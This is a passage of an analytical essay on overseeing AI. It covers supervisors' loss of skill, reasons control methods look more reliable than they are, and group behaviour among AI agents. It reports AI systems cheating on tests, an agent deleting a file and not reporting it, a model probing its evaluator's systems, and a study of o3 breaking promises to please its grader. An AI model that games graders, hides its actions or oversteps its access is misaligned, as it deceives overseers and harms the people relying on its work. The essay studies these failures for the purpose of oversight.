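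They did much worse at the mental side of flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot who can't land must climb away, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning.

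The study can't show that these pilots used to do better, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers and there was no comparison group that had flown without automation. Forgetting is still a likely explanation for the navigation errors, because all 16 pilots had learned to navigate without the computer and none still practised it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills by closely following what the automation does, but easily distracted pilots might have made more errors anyway.

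In a 1971 experiment on forgetting, researchers trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots' handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position declined significantly. Supervising AI depends mostly on mental skills like these.

An airspeed failure like the simulated one occurred on Air France flight 447 in 2009. The automatic system handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed the lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. That suggests the crew may never have learned the skill they needed, rather than having learned and forgotten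 it.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. The centres then switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool was introduced.

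The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

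This before-and-after design can't show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took on many more patients from their waiting lists. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their earlier rates had been high by chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds other doctors' criticism that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. It did fall, though, from 0.54 to 0.43, narrowly missing significance.

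The study also found that endoscopists detected adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations in the months after AI arrived, down from 28.4% of unassisted examinations before. If the tool worked and the patients were similar, the rate should have gone up. Either the patients had changed, the endoscopists had become less attentive even with AI switched on, or the difference was due to chance.

A later study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

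| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss. These endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

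Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If both results are right, people may pay less attention during periods when they can rely on AI and recover once it is gone. That would be reassuring about permanent loss of ability, but less so about supervision, which takes place while the AI is in use.

### Skills that never form

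Someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by having 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. A random half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a no-AI quiz on the library. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The AI users were not significantly faster at the tasks.

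This study assigned the assistant at random, so it can show cause and effect, which the studies of pilots and endoscopists can't. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to fix them on their own.

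Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also took only about an hour per person and tested one library, whereas learning a profession takes years. On the other hand, the assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an old model, and today's coding agents leave much less for the user to do.

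Longer-term evidence is weaker at establishing cause and effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. This may be because competitions that ban AI select people who kept learning while using it.

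### After two generations

Bainbridge noticed that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of 1983. The plants were "riding on their skills", and later generations would not have those skills. Someone who started work at 22 in 2022, just as chatbots were becoming popular, will turn 67 in 2067. In any occupation that adopted AI quickly, almost everyone still working by then will have learned the job with it. By 2112, less than a century after 2022, almost everyone will also have had teachers who learned it that way.

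No study has measured a loss of skill across generations, so this step of the argument relies only on the proposed mechanism. Existing research may also understate the risk. Casner and colleagues found that pilots keep their handling skills, but warn that this may not hold if future pilots get less thorough initial training.

The loss would also become harder to detect. The Polish study was possible because the centres had records from before AI arrived. Once nobody works without AI, there will be no such baseline. Measurement is already difficult. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they couldn't. But assignments and exams differ in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence of how AI affected the students' skills.

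Supervisors need not lose this ability. Aviation rules require pilots to keep up their instrument flying, with no more than six months between practice. Other professions could set similar rules to keep some people in practice. AI could also teach, as it may have done for the programmers who asked it about concepts. But practicing without AI takes time, and it will look more wasteful as AI gets better at the work.

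### The calculator objection

People often give up old skills without serious harm. Few adults can do long division quickly, and nobody seems worse off for it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the few small studies of deskilling by AI with a large body of pooled research on earlier technologies, which suggests the opposite. It also notes that people working with AI are often more capable than they were before. If the AI is always available and reliable, it may not matter much what people can do without it.

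The comparison with calculators works when people can check the tool without the skill they have lost. Anyone who doubts a calculator can try another brand or make a rough estimate. The rules of arithmetic don't change, and a calculator that multiplies correctly today will do so next year, so accountants could safely stop adding up columns by hand and spend their time on tax planning.

Supervision fails when judging an answer takes the same expertise as producing it. A manager who can't assess a borrower can't tell whether an AI system has assessed one well before the loan's outcome is known. The same problem applies to decisions about how to train the next AI system, whose results may take years to show and have many possible causes.

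Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The second reply seems stronger, because calculators stayed the same for years while people learned what to expect from them.

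Many jobs contain both kinds of task. A programmer can safely forget how to write a sorting routine, because a simple test will show whether the list is in order. It is harder to test whether a billing program does everything the business needs, because someone has to think of each case to check, such as refunds. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers caught hidden defects of this kind far more often than beginners. If people learn to spot such defects mainly by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, they can't safely stop writing code and expect to keep that skill.

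## Why control methods look more reliable than they are

Even skilled, attentive supervisors depend on control methods and on an estimate of how well those methods work. That estimate tends to be too high for four reasons. Tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to test. When developers work to improve a score, it can stop measuring what it used to. Developers check their methods on weaker systems than the ones they will later use them to control. And safeguards that look separate can share a fault.

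Any estimate also depends on an argument, and the argument itself may be wrong.

### The risk of a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined scientific reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at some tiny number. Such a number holds only if the report's argument is sound. The actual risk also includes whatever danger remains if the argument is flawed:

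P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates that a control method has a one in a million chance of failing disastrously. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of disaster is 1%. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand, which is about 100 times the developer's figure.

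Almost all of that total comes from the possible flaw. If the developer refined the calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand. If outside review instead cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the total would fall to about one in 90,000.

Serious flaws in scientific papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers never get retracted. The flaw may lie in the theory, the model of the particular case, or the arithmetic. In 1954, for example, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but they left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model.

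A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. A particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States operated for five years under a safety report that estimated the risk of destroying the Earth at below two in a billion per year. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then noticed that the report used the Earth's long survival as evidence, even though people can only observe a planet that has survived. They corrected the argument and estimated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. This is why the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues consider this figure the hardest part to estimate.

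Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate risks, uncertainty about an argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed. But when the claimed risk is close to zero, nearly any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly argues that when courts are given a low enough estimate of a disaster's probability, the estimate is more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

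Few people would claim that AI control has only a one in a million risk of failure, and correcting for possible flaws in the argument matters less when the claimed risk is larger. But the correction can still account for most of the total risk if the argument is weak. If the claimed risk is 0.1%, and there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is, the total risk is about 1.1%. These inputs are guesses, but 20% does not seem too high when researchers have had only a few years to find mistakes in the field.

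### What tests leave out

An agent's behaviour can depend on many circumstances, such as whether the task is urgent, a tool is broken or two instructions conflict. Twenty such yes-or-no circumstances can combine in more than a million ways, and 10,000 tests would cover less than 1% of them. Most combinations probably don't affect its behaviour, but developers can't tell in advance which ones do.

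The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap in its testing by accident. Its researchers give models cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment, with rules about what is out of bounds. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one task that the researchers misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to finish and eventually tried to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A correctly configured test would not have shown how the model behaves when it cannot complete a task honestly, a situation that is common outside tests.

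Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. A test also cannot reveal a trait that a model does not express under the test's conditions.

Measured rates of cheating vary greatly from test to test. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs for each model, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 9.1% of runs and three OpenAI models in 11.4% to 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a much higher rate from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR found that the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. Training may explain some of the difference between the two Claude models, but the tasks probably explain more. Either result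 alone would be a poor guide to how often a model will try to cheat on a third kind of task.

### When a measure becomes a target

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships tended to break down once policymakers relied on them for control. The same thing can happen to safety scores, even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of an agent, all of which cheat on 5% of tasks, and tests each version on 100 tasks. There is about a 98% chance that at least one version will cheat no more than once. If the developer releases the best-scoring version and publishes its score, the published cheating rate will probably be 1% or less, even though the agent cheats 5% of the time. Testing the released version on new tasks would expose the error, but using those tasks to pick the best of the 100 versions again would bring it back.

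Training applies stronger pressure than selection. If a model gets a good grade by using a loophole during reinforcement learning, the part of training based on graded attempts, it learns to use that loophole more often. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this reward hacking, and it is the cheating that AISI and METR measured.

Cheating can distort a widely used score for a long time before anyone notices. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the tasks honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits had made the problem look small. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These percentages have different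 denominators and cover different models, which explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Because Cybench measures hacking skill, the inflated scores made models look more dangerous than they were, whereas inflated scores on a reliability test would make them look safer.

### Models that aim to please the grader

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever earns a good grade, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training.

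The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these beliefs, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task, although they needed it to finish.

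| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late version. The late version sided with the grader in both cases, and its honesty depended largely on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, produced a similar result.

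The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the late version followed the grader over users or leadership more than the early version did, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better. But the increase in following the grader was small or uncertain in two of the four main tests.

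These results come from a single training run of an old model, and mostly from short programming tasks. The released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues do not show that today's products behave this way. Still, their result makes good scores on safety tests weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a model that mainly seeks good grades should do well whenever it expects the grader to reward safe behaviour. Training such a model on its failures might stop it from seeking grades, or might only teach it more about what graders reward.

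### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

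| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

It is partly good news that at least one model scored below 1%, because it shows that cheating is not an unavoidable result of modern training. The range of scores also fits AISI's finding that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability and seemed to depend heavily on how developers trained each model.

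The exact rates are less certain than the general pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 also averaged 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean an average of eight cheats in 1,000 unattended jobs, if it carried over to real work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data and distort the scores. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

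The low scores also leave open the question Højmark and colleagues raise. A model that never wants to cheat would score close to zero, and so would one that refrains because it expects a grader to object. This doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is the second kind of model, but its score alone can't rule that out.

### Methods checked on weaker systems

The evidence for a control method comes partly from older models, which are usually weaker than the model it now has to control. In most engineering, relying on older evidence causes little trouble, because next year's lorries will cross a bridge in the same way as this year's. But AI systems differ from the machines that traditional safety analysis deals with. Barrett and colleagues note that such analysis works best when systems behave predictably and don't learn or develop new capabilities.

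The o3 experiment shows how quickly this kind of evidence can go out of date. Someone who had measured the early version might have concluded that beliefs about the grader made only a modest difference, but that conclusion would have been wrong for the model later in the same training run.

AISI expects a similar problem with detection. It now combines an automated monitor with people who read the records by hand. It knows of no undetected cheating in its published results, but it would have little way of knowing. It warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often. Højmark and colleagues similarly worry that their own method may stop working if a model detects that someone has altered its beliefs.

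A better monitor is usually another AI model, which someone then has to check. This weakens the best reason to doubt that control methods will fall behind, which is that monitors can improve along with the systems they watch. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and that people may struggle to verify the resulting oversight.

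### Safeguards that share a fault

Developers rarely rely on just one safeguard. They might train a model to refuse dangerous actions, have a second model watch it, and ask a person to approve whatever the monitor flags. Suppose each of three safeguards examines every dangerous action and misses 10%. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

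If one shared fault disables all three safeguards in 2% of cases, their combined miss rate is at least 2%, which is 20 times the rate calculated by assuming that they fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, although a calculation that assumed independence would show another tenfold improvement.

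Testing the safeguards one at a time won't reveal the shared fault. Each can still miss 10% of cases overall if it misses the 2% with the shared fault and about 8.2% of the rest. The three separate tests would give the same results whether all three safeguards missed the same case 0.1% of the time or just over 2% of the time. Telling these apart requires running all the safeguards on the same cases and counting how often they fail together.

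AI safeguards can share faults in many ways. An agent and its monitor may be copies of the same model, or may have learned the same mistaken idea from similar training data. Three monitors may all read the same log, which leaves out an important event. A human reviewer who works from an AI-written summary misses whatever the summary omits. Agents can also pick up faults from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, in experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

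Independence strengthens safety arguments in the same way. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create dangerous black holes. The study argued that any such black holes would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and evidence from the stars would still rule out a fast-growing kind. Each argument covers some of the ways the others could fail, so together they add much more than three reports that all rely on one theory.

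### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, the second as a backup for the first. But cold weather stiffened both rings, and pressure could bend the joint so that the backup could not seal. In 1982 NASA had formally stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup, but some engineers and managers still treated it as one.

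The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

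Better evidence was available from earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. A safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success must be close to 1. They were treating how safe the Shuttle needed to be as evidence of how safe it was.

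The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. By the same 95% standard used for clean records of AI agents, that record rules out only risks above about 12% per flight. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses would have been about 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 had been right, but about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right. It is far more likely that the managers' argument was flawed than that NASA was so unlucky.

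Engineers first found damage to an O-ring after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. When later flights returned with damaged rings, some officials cited a safety factor of three because the rings had burned only a third of the way through. Feynman objected that a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load has no safety factor, because it was not supposed to crack at all.

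The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded that engineers and managers had followed the rules, contrary to the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In Vaughan's account, each time they found damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and approved the next flight. When that flight returned safely, they came to expect such damage, and somewhat worse damage then looked like a small departure from normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather, but their past approvals weakened their case and they lacked the data to prove that cold had caused the earlier damage.

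Accepting an anomaly is sometimes reasonable, because every complex machine has some and an organisation that stopped work for each of them would never finish anything. The fatal anomaly is also easier to identify after an accident than before it. The Shuttle team erred by treating safe returns as a substitute for understanding why the rings were burning. AI developers could make the same error with cheating. Researchers reported it in leading models more than a year before AISI's tests, and developers still release models that sometimes cheat. If developers judge each new model mainly by whether it cheats less than the last one, a rate that would once have alarmed them can come to seem normal.

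*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the hard evidence available to the Shuttle's engineers differs only in degree from the opinion behind warnings about AI. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because training can change how an AI system behaves under inspection, while a booster can't respond to being inspected.

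### The illusion of control

Along with organisational habits, the illusion of control may be part of the explanation. The psychologist Ellen Langer described it in 1975 as people's tendency to overestimate their influence over events, particularly when they have made a choice. In one experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar, with some choosing their ticket and others being given one. When later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. Some of the difference may reflect attachment to the ticket rather than a belief in better odds.

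In an experiment by Ellen Langer and Jane Roth, students predicted a series of coin tosses, and the researchers rigged the results so that everyone had the same total number of correct predictions. Students whose successes came early thought they were better at predicting than those whose successes came later. If people judge control methods the same way, a method that does well in its first months may keep a good reputation even if its later record doesn't support it.

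Expertise does not seem to prevent the illusion of control. Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003) asked 107 traders at investment banks in London to press keys that they were told might influence a moving index on a screen. The keys did nothing. Traders who thought they had more influence tended to earn less and get lower ratings from their managers, though this is only a correlation. Tasks like these also exaggerate the problem, because people who have no control can only overestimate it. Developers and users do have some control over AI systems, so they could overestimate or underestimate it.

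The illusion is likely to arise when users instruct AI agents, because users write the instructions and then watch what happens. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instruction against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts. But some instructions made cheating more common in four of the 22 models, and eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest one. A user who adds a rule and then sees no cheating in a few runs will probably credit the rule, even if the agent would have behaved well without it.

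### When testing and accidents correct the estimate

One objection is that people learn from tests and accidents. Kouremetis's audit exposed problems with scores that had gone largely unquestioned in earlier audits. AISI strengthened its systems after the security alert. NASA redesigned the booster joint, and the new joint caused no losses in the remaining 110 Shuttle flights.

Correction works best when failures are frequent and quickly visible, and when small failures have the same causes as large ones. Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate of a rare disaster against the smaller, more common failures that the same reasoning predicts. For example, if a developer says a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous actions, a tester could plant 3,000 harmless imitations and expect about three misses. Thirty misses would discredit the claim within days, without any disaster.

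Planted faults also make cheating easier to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that both human and AI judges can be unreliable, and builds detectable shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one. However, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found an AI judge highly effective at spotting cheating in clear cases. Ambiguous cases are harder to judge. Planted faults can also only resemble failures that someone has already imagined.

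Real incidents fill some of that gap. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents overstepped their limits, some of them involving deception. In none of them did an agent effectively disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them "if applied". This is evidence that current methods work, but it is selective, because a list of known incidents can't include an agent that successfully hid what it did. The condition "if applied" also matters. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which implies that developers did not always use them.

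Developers can also weaken a test by training the model on the failures it found. A better score on the same test is then poor evidence that the model has improved elsewhere. Developers need a separate test that was not used in training, preferably run by someone who gains nothing from a good result.

The lessons people draw from an accident can be too narrow. After Challenger, insulating foam kept breaking off the Shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the vehicle during launch. The design did not allow for this either, but the Shuttles kept returning, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. The investigators found much the same pattern Vaughan had described. NASA had fixed the joint but still counted safe returns as evidence of safety,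 even though it learned within a few weeks of each launch whether the crew had survived.

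## What happens when AI systems communicate with one another

Most tests described so far examine one AI system at a time. When systems exchange messages, each one's output becomes part of another's input, and a group can behave in ways that none of its members would alone. Testing the members separately may not reveal this behaviour.

People also can't read everything that a large group of agents writes. A group of n agents forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. If every pair exchanged 200 words a day, one person could read the ten agents' messages in about 40 minutes, but the 1,000 agents would write about 100 million words a day, enough to occupy more than 800 full-time readers. Most pairs would probably never exchange a word, and the owner could have other AI models do the reading. But even a complete transcript may not help much, because some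 group effects build up from ordinary exchanges that each look harmless.

Companies still have good reasons to let agents communicate. In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in a set of software projects, while agents working separately found 21. The group also processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. But the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company that wants to find as many as possible would use both.

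### Shared conventions and collective bias

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether agents would develop a convention that nobody had chosen for them. In the experiment, 24 agents, all copies of the same language model, played the naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each named a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

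With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by the 15th round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, and some groups developed a favourite even though their individual members started with none. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, close enough to half to be chance. By its third encounter, it chose M about 56% of the time, averaged over the histories it was likely to have.

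The bias came from how the model reacted to failed matches. Agents that failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while agents that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%. This made M slightly more common, so agents that chose M matched more often and kept using it.

A test of a single agent's first choice would miss this bias. Each agent does have the bias, though, and testers could find it by giving one agent every possible history and comparing its answers. Two words and a memory of five encounters allow only 1,365 histories, but agents that write to each other in ordinary prose have far too many to test.

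The researchers also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models, when asked, answered that they were playing against a single opponent and that the best strategy was to stick with the first choice that worked. That strategy would have left different pairs stuck on different letters. A model that was only reproducing a known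 result should also not abandon an established convention because a few agents keep using another one.

This is a good answer to the claim that the models were following a script. But the game rewards agents for matching, so it can't show whether they would converge when they gain nothing by it.

### The effect of group size

Three of the same researchers and a colleague then varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the letters with pairs of socially sensitive words, such as "her" and "his". They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then had a program play the game using those probabilities. This let them simulate much larger groups than would have been practical with real models.

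In one case, copies of GPT-4o had to agree on either "White" or "African". A single agent with no history had no clear preference.

| Agents in the group | Groups that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky matches early on can settle the outcome in a small group, but in a large group luck averages out and a slight bias determines the result. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, heads will win a best-of-three contest only 51.5% of the time, but will be in the majority about 98% of the time after 10,001 tosses.

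Above a certain group size, which Flint and colleagues call the critical population size, the outcome is certain. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups sometimes reversed their members' individual preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The word that groups settled on also varied by model, and was "her" for two models and "his" for the other two.

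Groups of 1,000 do not show variety similar to the 72% to 28% split seen in groups of ten, so a developer who tested only the smaller groups could be misled. However, large groups were more predictable than small ones, and Flint and colleagues derived equations that forecast their behaviour. These forecasts require knowing how a model responds to every history, which is realistic only for very simple games.

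All the agents in a group also came from the same model, and any agent could meet any other. The "misalignment" in the paper's title means a gap between what the group settles on and what its members prefer. It doesn't mean either choice harms anyone.

### Conversations that settle into recurring states

Agents in open conversation have much more freedom than agents choosing between two words, but their conversations also tend to settle into recurring patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They used software that converts each text into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content, so that they could measure the distance between texts.

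When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out much like those of other models but gradually moved towards an end state typical of that model. Ko and Geiping call these end states attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system settles into from many starting points. The pattern remained when they repeated some debates and when they told the models to discuss the topic without taking sides.

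When two different models debated, they ended on average about 24% closer together than their separate end states. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' end states, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Models paired with Claude Haiku 4.5 began to comment more on the conversation itself, as it does, and some other models led their partners into flattery. The models' opinions showed no such pattern. Some models softened their positions, while Grok 4.1 argued for the same side throughout.

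In an earlier, more extreme case, Anthropic observed that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 progressed from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges made up largely of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed but unproven explanation is that each copy responded with slightly more warmth than its partner had shown. A tendency that grew by 5% every turn would be more than 11 times as strong after 50 turns (1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5).

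Someone who chatted with the model for ten minutes might notice that it was friendly but would have no reason to expect the end state. People also change the subject or get bored, which probably keeps most conversations from going that far. Agents working on tasks get new information from files and tools, so this kind of drift should matter most in groups that run for a long time with little outside input.

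### Small quirks that compound

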